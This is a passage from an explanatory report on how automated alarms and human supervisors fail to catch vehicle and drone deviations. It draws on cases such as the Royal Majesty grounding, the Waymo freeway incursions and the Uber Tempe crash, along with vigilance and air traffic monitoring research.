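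Reynolds and Hansman explain that engineers can use signal detection theory, the statistics of distinguishing a signal from noise, to set a threshold based on their goals for false alarms and misses. They also point out that a monitor's model of normal behaviour is never perfect, and that errors in the model can look like real deviations. The actual rates of false alarms and misses may therefore differ from the goals if the assumptions behind the threshold are wrong.

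### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

These calculations all assume that readings scatter around the vehicle's true position. If the position source is wrong, the vehicle and its monitor can both have the wrong position, and changing the threshold will not help.

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston and had drifted 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) west of its route. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

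About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable had separated from its GPS antenna enough to interrupt the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which uses compass and speed readings to estimate a ship's position from its last known one. Its estimates did not allow for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The drift averaged only half a knot but continued for about 33 hours.

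The autopilot had an alarm for straying more than 200 metres from the planned route. The alarm compared the route with the position from the GPS receiver, and the autopilot used that same position to steer along the route. So the reported error stayed small while the real error grew to more than 150 times the limit.

A second alarm was meant to detect a bad position. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and compared it with the receiver's, again with a limit of 200 metres. In the past, when something blocked the antenna's view of the satellites, the reported position jumped about, usually for a few minutes, and the alarm typically sounded. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions depended on the same compass and speed readings and were almost identical.

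The receiver marked its data as invalid. Its maker, Raytheon, assumed that any connected device would check the marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or an unchanging position, so it did not program the autopilot to read the marker. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to indicate that this kind of receiver had switched to dead reckoning.

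The ship had six checks that could have revealed the problem.

| Check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Alarm for leaving the route | It used the position that the autopilot was steering by |
| Alarm for a bad position | Both positions came from the same compass and speed readings |
| Receiver's own warning | It chirped for one second and showed small letters on a display in the chart room |
| Hourly positions plotted by officers | The officers took them from the same GPS receiver |
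| Depth alarm | Its limit was 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Nobody compared it carefully with the GPS position |

The position error did not affect the depth alarm, which measured the water under the ship. Crews set the alarm's limit to zero in port to stop it from sounding constantly, and nobody had changed it back, so the alarm was disabled for the voyage.

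The crew also had evidence that the ship was in the wrong place. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about when and where he expected one, but it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer later told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer took no action. The NTSB found that the officers relied too heavily on the automated display, and it also included poor training and deficiencies in the bridge system's design in the probable cause.

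The ship's alarms failed for different reasons. The two position alarms shared their inputs with the equipment they were supposed to check, so adding a third alarm that used the same GPS position would have made no difference. The receiver's warning was correct, but the installer had not connected its external alarm switch to a loud alarm.

### Jamming and spoofing

Radio interference can affect every vehicle in an area, while a loose cable affects only one ship. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so a receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so a receiver may report a position that looks normal but is wrong.

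The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The first figure counts events and the second counts flights, so the gap between them does not show that interference suddenly increased.

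Careen gives 38.7 million flights for 2025, or about 3.2 million a month, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation from the airline association IATA. If the month in the spoofing estimate had similar traffic, a little over 1 per cent of flights encountered false signals. This worldwide average is of little use to a particular drone company because interference is concentrated in certain regions. In June 2026 the Latvian news agency LETA reported hundreds of GPS disturbances in Latvia's airspace and said that they remained at a high level (*GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī*, 2026).

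Interference also happens far from war zones. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a nearby military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. This sequence alone does not prove that the jamming caused the crash. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) concluded that the FAA needed to do more to prevent spoofing and jamming attacks on aviation systems.

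Spoofing would affect the parcel drone much as the loose cable affected the Royal Majesty. If false signals moved the drone's reported position west by 1 metre every second, its autopilot would correct by flying east at the same rate, so the reported position would stay on the route. After five minutes the drone would be 300 metres from where it should be. A monitor with a 10-metre threshold would still raise its usual 18 false alarms an hour, but none would be evidence of the drift.

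Moving the monitor to the ground does not solve this problem if the monitor still depends on the position the drone transmits. A traffic service could compare that position with radar or another ground-based measurement, although a small drone at low height may be hard for radar to detect. Jamming is easier to handle because engineers can program a flag for the loss of a satellite position, but they have to make sure the flag reaches someone.

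### On the route but in breach

Even perfectly accurate position data does not show whether a vehicle is breaking a requirement that its route omits. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into closed construction areas.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. The DMV's order restricting Waymo's driverless freeway operations took effect on 11 November. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the department, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions"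 into zones with workers and equipment. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing.

*No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) describes the history that "recurring" refers to. In April, Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between traffic cones. Waymo stopped its freeway service that month and recalled 3,871 driving systems in June. It returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July with software that was supposed to handle closures and construction better, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

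Waymo replied to the November order that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the DMV to resume service, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

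The known incursions can accurately be called both "isolated" and "recurring." Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so incursions are rare per trip. But most of those trips may not use a freeway, and a fair rate would be the number of incursions per construction zone passed. Even a low rate could justify the order, because a car moving at freeway speed could severely injure a road worker.

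A route flag would help little in such a case. Cones across a lane do not change the route stored in a car, so a car that follows its route between them has a cross-track error close to zero. An outdated plan is part of the problem, since a current map would show the closure. But in its recall filing, as Walford describes it, Waymo attributed the May incursions to driving systems that either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

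These two failures need different checks. A monitor that shares the car's cameras and software will miss the same cones, but one with a separate source of information, such as a feed of road closures, might detect the violation. If the car detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid another vehicle, the monitor can raise a flag, but someone still has to judge whether the manoeuvre was right. It may be sensible if the closed lane is empty, but disastrous if people are working there.

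The incursions also show how one fault can affect many cars in a fleet. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. Cars with the same software and map are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so a company should not treat each car as an independent test.

### Independent sensors, integrity alarms and models

The Royal Majesty is an unusual case because investigators established both when the fault began and when the ship went aground, which makes it possible to estimate how much warning several remedies could have given. The table lists the estimates. The depth figure is the NTSB's. The other two follow from the times in its report, and the Loran-C figure also assumes that the ship drifted at a steady rate.

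| Remedy | Warning before the grounding |
|---|---|
| A loud alarm connected to the GPS receiver | About 33 hours |
| An alarm for a difference of two nautical miles between GPS and Loran-C | About 29 hours |
| The depth alarm, set to its usual 3 metres | Possibly as long as 40 minutes |

The Loran-C result shows that an independent sensor can be valuable even if it is much less accurate than the main one. Near Bermuda, the ship's navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile, so an alarm with a limit of 200 metres would have sounded constantly. A limit of two miles would have allowed for that difference and still given the crew more than a day to find the loose cable. The NTSB concluded that such an alarm might have prevented the accident.

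Whether sensors fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose each of two position sources is wrong on one flight in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, both will be wrong on about one flight in 10,000. Two satellite receivers on the same drone share many causes of failure, including jamming, spoofing and a tall building nearby. A camera that recognises landmarks would share fewer of them, though it might not work in fog.

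A monitor that compares two sources will raise a flag when either is wrong, but it cannot identify which one. With a third source, it can often identify the faulty one by majority vote, but the extra source adds weight and expense, which matter on a small drone.

An integrity alarm warns that a sensor's output may be unreliable. In principle it is the quickest way to detect a lost signal, because it does not have to wait for the vehicle to drift. The Royal Majesty's receiver had one, but it failed because of wiring, placement and software. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. It also recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part could fail and trace the consequences through the system. The board thought this analysis would probably have exposed the flaws in the ship's navigation equipment. Spoofing is harder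 for an integrity alarm to detect than a lost signal, because a false signal may pass the receiver's own tests.

Model-based detection compares a system's state with a predicted state, and Reynolds and Hansman's residual is based on this comparison. The method's best measured gain is in speed. In Reynolds and Hansman's simulation of a missed turn, comparing the target direction as well as the position cut detection time by more than 20 seconds. But the simulation used accurate positions, so it does not measure how well the method detects false ones.

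The Royal Majesty's alarm for a bad position was a simple model-based detector. Besides sharing inputs, it could miss an error that grew slowly. Whenever the receiver's position was within 200 metres of the autopilot's prediction, the autopilot accepted it and started its next prediction from there. Even with a separate compass and speed sensor, an error that grew by a few metres between comparisons would never have set off the alarm. A designer could reduce this risk by also running a longer prediction without resetting it, although that prediction's own errors would build up.

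A monitor with a better model of the parcel drone might not detect slow spoofing either. To move east at 1 metre per second while flying north at 15, the drone has to point about 4 degrees to the right of its route. It would have to point the same way to hold its route in a crosswind of 1 metre per second from the right. A monitor can distinguish the two cases only with an independent measurement of the wind. Reynolds and Hansman similarly point out that the statistical filters engineers often use to predict behaviour need accurate models of both the system and its noise, which are hard to build for aircraft because of unknown disturbances and human control.

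The main remedy for the Waymo cars so far has been better recognition of construction zones. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, before the software update, and three did so on one day in November, after it. These figures cannot show whether the update helped without the number of closures that the cars passed correctly in each period. Potter says that before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the driving system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

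Outside information could also help. If one car enters a closure, or a road worker reports it, the company could mark the closure on the map for every other car. California already has a similar rule for emergencies. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that emergency officials can send a company an electronic geofence, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.5 kilometres in that time. A message that takes two minutes to work could keep later cars out of a closure, but the first car might already have passed the workers.

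## How human monitors fail

A person watching the road might have stopped the first car before it reached the workers. A drone pilot might notice spoofing that a route flag cannot detect, because the camera view would not match the drone's position on the map. Both would have to be looking at the right moment, probably after many uneventful hours. The officers of the Royal Majesty failed to notice for 33 hours that their position was wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how often such watchers fail.

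### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small jumps, one a second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half hour, or about once in 150 jumps.

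People missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each half hour after that. This decline in detecting rare events over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it occurred between the first half hour and the second.

These rates do not carry over directly to a drone pilot. A double jump is over in a moment, whereas a drone that has settled 40 metres off its route stays visible there on the map, so the pilot can notice it on a later glance. Poor vigilance may therefore delay detection rather than prevent it. But if the drone is drifting towards a playground, a delay of a few seconds may be as bad as missing the deviation entirely.

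Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer signals the longer they watch. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching is tiring and uses up mental resources. Others blame boredom, which lets the mind wander. A third explanation is that people see signals as well as before but become less willing to report them, because after an hour with few signals they expect none and want stronger evidence.

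When an operator reports fewer real deviations, the false alarm rate can help show whether the operator has become less able to detect them or less willing to report them. Suppose a pilot starts a shift by reporting 80 per cent of real deviations and wrongly reporting 10 per cent of normal flights. Two hours later, the pilot reports only 60 per cent of real deviations. If false reports have fallen to about 3 per cent, then by the standard calculation in signal detection theory the pilot can still tell the two kinds of flight apart as well as before, and has only become more cautious about reporting. If false reports are still at 10 per cent, the pilot has become worse at telling them apart. Rewards for reporting might correct the caution, but a reduced ability to detect deviations calls for rest or a clearer display.

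See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* and found that sensitivity fell over time, by an amount that depended on the task, including how quickly events arrived. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that people in many such experiments raise almost no false alarms, and that the usual calculation can then show a loss of sensitivity when people have only become more cautious. To avoid this problem, McCarley and Yamani (2021) designed a test that compared the first and last parts of a 20-minute task done by 99 young adults. They found more caution, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses of attention in the last part. If all three contribute, a single remedy is unlikely to be enough.

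### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
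| 50 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 30 per cent |

The tools were no harder to see in the last condition. People who rarely found one gave up sooner and answered "no" more readily.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that some of these misses occurred because people had got used to pressing the "no" key and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Later studies suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers in the clinic, compared with 12 per cent when radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers. Wolfe and colleagues also found the effect in newly trained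 airport screeners.

Real deviations by the parcel drone are much rarer than the tools were in any of these experiments. At one deviation per 1,000 flight hours, a pilot who watches a single drone for 1,500 hours a year will see one or two a year. Wolfe's figures are not a reliable guide to performance at that rate, since looking at separate pictures is different from watching a moving map. But the direction of the effect is worrying. If better navigation makes deviations half as common, a pilot will probably catch a smaller share of them, while an automatic flag with the same threshold will still catch the same share.

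### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why designers keep giving people the job of monitoring. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators to do whatever could not be automated and to check that the automation works. Experiments like Mackworth's had already shown that people do such checking badly. Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the task is hardest, and by then their skills have faded from lack of use.

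Bainbridge added that companies often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster or weigh more information than a person can. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An alarm could monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, which nobody did on the Royal Majesty.

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check automation less when they expect it to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it with a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel while software watched the engine gauges. People were supposed to step in when the software failed to correct a fault. They detected about 82 per cent of these failures when the software's reliability kept changing, but about 33 per cent when it was constant. People whose only task was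 to watch the gauges did much better, so the problem came partly from having other work to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey collected such findings in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not remove it. On this account, complacency is partly a sensible way to divide limited attention. If one of a pilot's two screens has been right for a year, the pilot has good reason to look at the other, and doing so causes harm only when the first screen is wrong.

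Giving the supervisor less to do does not necessarily help. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020) describes an experiment by Saxby and colleagues with 168 people in a driving simulator. For 30 minutes, one group steered along a curved road in gusting wind, while another supervised a car that drove itself. Everyone then drove by hand for four minutes, knowing that an emergency would come. The people who had only supervised crashed more often, although they had done less physical work. This shows that supervision can leave people less alert for what follows, but the experiment did not measure how many faults they would have missed while supervising.

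Fatigue may not be the only reason human monitors fail. DiMatteo and colleagues report that Solís-Marcos and colleagues saw driving get worse after only a few minutes of supervision, too soon for tiredness to be the cause. They explained it with a theory that people's attention shrinks to fit an easier task, so people stop making the effort to look further ahead even though they have capacity to spare.

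### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber test car that Elish discusses struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Onboard cameras and computers recorded both the software and the operator, so the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually detailed account of how a human monitor failed.

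Uber asked its operators to watch the road and the driving system, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet and take control in an emergency. The operator that night had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She had no disciplinary record and had won a performance award a few months earlier.

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash.

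| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second wait, without braking or giving an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Waiting | Looks up |
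| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

Uber had added the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the wait, the system checked the hazard while the operator was supposed to act. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard even to soften the impact. To limit the effect of false alarms, Uber therefore relied on the operator to catch hazards the software missed.

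Uber had removed two other protections. One was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, disabled partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

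The other protection was a second operator. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. A new tablet made recording simpler, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and there was no longer anyone in the next seat to notice if the operator was using a phone.

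Every Uber test car had a camera facing inwards, so Uber could have found out what its operators were doing. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the crash. The 18 cases should have suggested to Uber that the problem was common, although nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many recordings the supervisors checked.

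The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision of operators and protection against complacency as contributing factors. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Streaming a television show at work was also a deliberate breach of the rules, but the two explanations are compatible. A driver who had to steer could not have looked down for 26.5 seconds without leaving the lane. This operator had looked down for that long with no ill effect, and the car's reliability led her to believe that it was safe to look away.

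The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator had 3.5 seconds, counting from when the software first detected the pedestrian.

That margin is small by aircraft standards. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah explain that US flight-test guidance assumes a pilot will take one second to detect an autopilot fault and three more to react. Four seconds would have been too long in Tempe, though someone with a foot over the brake should be faster than a pilot in cruise. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second assumption to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly,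 and point out that test pilots know which fault is coming.

One study examined 48 road crashes in which the driver should have overridden or backed up the car's automation. Ten of the rear-end crashes had usable data. In three of these, the driver braked but not hard enough. In the other seven, the driver could not have avoided the crash because the car was going too fast when the hazard appeared. The sample is small, and in at least one case the only automation in use was a collision warning. Still, the study shows that some failures blamed on inattention would have happened even with a vigilant operator.

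### People and algorithms watching drones

Ideally, researchers would show the same drone flights to trained pilots and to an algorithm, and count the misses and false alarms of each. The closest studies each provide only part of this comparison.

Almannaei (2020), in *Design and Test of an Autonomy Monitoring Service to Detect Divergent Behaviors*, tested an algorithm for monitoring fixed-wing drones. The algorithm simulates a copy of the drone flying the original plan in the same wind, and raises an alert if the monitored drone is more than 100 metres from the copy horizontally or 15 metres vertically. Over 39 trials, in which the monitored drone was also simulated, the algorithm caught all 95 changes of route or height that Almannaei introduced. It raised two false alarms in the 18 trials meant to show the effect of wind, both just after take-off.

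Catching 95 out of 95 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. The test was also fairly easy, because in the trials with a false route, the new route was half a mile from the old one and the drone was soon far beyond the 100-metre limit. False alarms in two flights out of 18 would be a nuisance for a company whose drones take off every few minutes.

No human watchers took part. Almannaei played both the attacker and the operator, and so knew when each attack would come. The comparison with humans relies on an email from one safety pilot, who would suspect a fault once a drone was 20 metres off its route, or 5 to 10 metres from its planned height. This limit is much stricter than the algorithm's, but it is unclear from the email whether the pilot would notice a 20-metre drift on a screen. Almannaei suggested using 50 to 60 metres in the algorithm instead of 20, because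 ordinary variation between the drone and its copy was larger than 20 metres.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of faults, including engine failures, sensor failures and heavy wind. Its detector combines 44 rules about how a drone's readings should relate to each other with a majority vote among five statistical models. In simulation it caught 93.84 per cent of anomalies, with a false positive rate of 2.33 per cent. If that rate applies to every reading, a detector that takes one reading a second would raise about 84 false alarms an hour. An operator would therefore need to use the detector's option to send an alert only when enough readings in a short period look wrong.

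Tan and colleagues also asked people to work out what was wrong with a simulated drone. People rated the broken rules 6.6 out of 7 for helping them understand the problem, and the raw data 3.2. This suggests that people find raw readings hard to interpret, but the ratings don't measure how often people detect faults.

More direct evidence comes from swarms, groups of robots that each follow simple rules and move together. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge when, and how badly, a simulated swarm was breaking up because some robots had stopped moving with the rest. People were poor at both, as in an earlier experiment that the study repeated. A computer analysis of how the robots clustered tracked the swarm's real condition. This result favours the algorithm, but Capiola and colleagues report a correlation for it, not a count of misses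 and false alarms, and they say the method needs more work before anyone can use it live.

Bullock, Noyes and colleagues, in *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, asked volunteers to spot a misbehaving swarm in a simulated search and rescue, and to decide whether its robots were faulty or malicious. The volunteers' accuracy depended on the kind of misbehaviour, so a company that tested its pilots on one type of fault could misjudge how they would handle others.

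Recent research examines how many vehicles one remote supervisor can follow. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watch seven-second clips of a moving drone swarm in four colours. One drone vanishes partway through, and the viewer has to name its colour. The experiment varies the size of the swarm and records how hard people find the task, including whether the size of the previous swarm affects how hard it seems. The task tests how well people can track many things at once over a few seconds, so it cannot show how well a supervisor would watch a fleet through a shift. The researchers do not present it as a model of real failures, because software could often flag a missing drone.

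Together, these studies support having software spot measurable changes in position and sensor readings. They are much weaker evidence about trained pilots, because none measured how often pilots on a normal shift miss a real deviation.

### Shorter watches

The decline in detection that Mackworth observed did not occur when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. A company that copied this arrangement would need about twice as many watchers.

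The benefit of breaks may be smaller outside the laboratory. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?*, found that professional baggage screeners kept up their performance for an hour, with or without scheduled breaks. However, screeners handle a steady stream of different bags, which is more engaging than watching a drone stay on its route.

After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Previously, they could drive for ten hours and needed a break only after four and a half. The new limits probably reduce fatigue, but they would not have prevented the crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Her longest look at the console came about 15 minutes after she began driving on public roads.

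### Inserted test events

If people miss rare targets because they are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies for the low-prevalence effect in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Most failed, but short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones afterwards.

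A drone company could show a false deviation on the pilot's map every two hours or so, and reveal that it was a test as soon as the pilot responded. The tests would also measure the pilot's miss rate, which can't be measured from real deviations because they are too rare. If a pilot missed 5 of 50 tests, the estimated miss rate would be 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 22 per cent.

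At one real deviation per 1,000 hours, the pilot would see 500 tests for every real deviation. Pilots might learn to recognise the tests by a small difference in how they look, or might treat a real deviation as another test and respond slowly. A test should therefore require the same response as a real event for as long as possible, without sending the drone an actual command. Tests also cover only the faults that someone thought to simulate, so they are a poor measure of a pilot's ability to notice an unexpected crane.

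### Monitoring the monitor

Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a camera that tracks the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

The recordings from Tempe show roughly how such a system might have worked there. The operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and a chime with a three-second limit would have sounded on only seven of those glances. On the last glance, it would have sounded about three seconds before the impact, and the operator would have had to be braking about one second later to stop in time. That chime would probably have come too late, but the earlier ones and a supervisor's phone call after the first lap might have ended the streaming long before.

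An attention monitor is also an automatic flag, with misses and false alarms. A camera can detect where an operator's eyes point but not whether the operator is thinking about the road. It would miss an operator who daydreams while staring straight ahead, and might flag one who glances at the tablet because the job requires it.

Suppose a monitor checks a pilot every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the pilot is inattentive at 5 per cent of the checks. The table compares two settings.

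| Setting | Lapses missed | False chimes |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 per cent of lapses and flags 5 per cent of attentive moments | About 2 an hour | 17 an hour |
| Catches 98 per cent of lapses and flags 15 per cent of attentive moments | About 1 every 3 hours | 51 an hour |

The second setting misses far fewer lapses, but an attentive pilot would hear a false chime almost every minute and might soon ignore them all. DiMatteo and colleagues found that most researchers treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. They argue that the right balance depends on whether people keep responding to a warning that is often wrong. If designers can find a warning that stays effective when repeated, as the team believes aviation has done for pilots, many false chimes are acceptable if they help catch a driver who has fallen asleep.

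## Whether alerts and operators work better together

A chime for an inattentive driver or a route flag works only if someone responds to it. Supporters of the third view, in which software flags problems and people judge them, think software is suited to comparing positions with plans and people to working out why the two differ. Alerts also spare the pilot from watching hours of normal flight for a rare event, the kind of task Mackworth's watchers failed at. Since most drones need no help most of the time, one pilot can look after many.

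This works only if the trigger catches nearly every deviation, the pilot takes its alerts seriously, and there is enough time to act. Air traffic researchers have measured some of these conditions on a task that closely resembles the parcel drone's.

### Fifty controllers at Memphis

Aircraft often land on parallel runways at the same time. A No Transgression Zone 2,000 feet (610 metres) wide lies between the two approach paths. If an aircraft strays towards the zone, one controller tries to turn it back, and another may order the aircraft on the neighbouring approach to turn away, a manoeuvre controllers call a breakout.

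*Two Simulation Studies of Precision Runway Monitoring of Independent Approaches* (Lind, 1993) tested a new monitoring system on 50 controllers, who worked in pairs at Memphis International Airport. The system had a more accurate radar, a colour display that exaggerated sideways movement, and a line showing where each aircraft would be in 10 seconds. When the software predicted that an aircraft would enter the zone within 10 seconds, the aircraft's symbol turned yellow and the controllers heard a spoken caution with its flight number. If the aircraft entered the zone, the symbol turned red and they heard a second warning.

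Each pair spent a week on 18 sessions of simulated arrivals. Most sessions lasted about an hour, and three to five aircraft strayed in each. Lind measured the time from the caution until the controller began speaking the breakout instruction.

With runways 3,400 feet apart, controllers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond when the radar updated every second and 2.8 seconds when it updated every 2.4 seconds. The slowest response took 16.3 seconds, when a fast aircraft strayed towards a slower one. Some controllers began speaking up to 2.8 seconds before the caution.

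Faster radar therefore did little to speed up the controllers' reactions, but it triggered the alert earlier. The table gives the average times in seconds at this runway spacing.

| Radar update | Turn towards the zone | Alert before entry | Response after alert | Instruction before entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 15 degrees | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Every second | 30 degrees | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
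| Every 2.4 seconds | 15 degrees | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Every 2.4 seconds | 30 degrees | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Every 4.8 seconds | 15 degrees | 4.2 | 4.0 | About 0 |
| Every 4.8 seconds | 30 degrees | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 too late |

With the slowest radar and the sharper turn, controllers spoke an average of two seconds after the straying aircraft entered the zone. For the gentler turn, Lind reports that they spoke 0.2 seconds after it entered, but the other times in the same table imply 0.2 seconds before. The warning from the 10-second prediction always averaged less than 10 seconds, presumably because an aircraft that is still turning reaches the zone sooner than it would by flying straight ahead.

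Controllers with no experience in the job responded in 2.4 seconds on average, while those with years of experience took 3.3 seconds. Lind suggests that experienced controllers took longer because they had more to consider or were confident enough to let the situation develop. A company that ranked its drone pilots by response speed might therefore wrongly favor the less experienced ones.

An average of 2.8 seconds would fit within the seven seconds the parcel drone's pilot has before the drone reaches the playground. But Lind's controllers had a prepared phrase to speak and did not have to work out why the aircraft had strayed. They also dealt with about four emergencies an hour, whereas real controllers in this job may go months without one. They watched their screens throughout, so the study did not test supervision by exception, where an alert has to interrupt a person who is doing something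 else.

### How much the alert itself contributes

Lind did not measure how quickly controllers responded without the alerts. All 50 controllers said that the alerts made straying aircraft easier to detect and deal with, and one remarked that "the boredom factor at final monitor is very high". These are opinions from people who had just spent a week with an impressive new display that improved on the old one in several ways at once.

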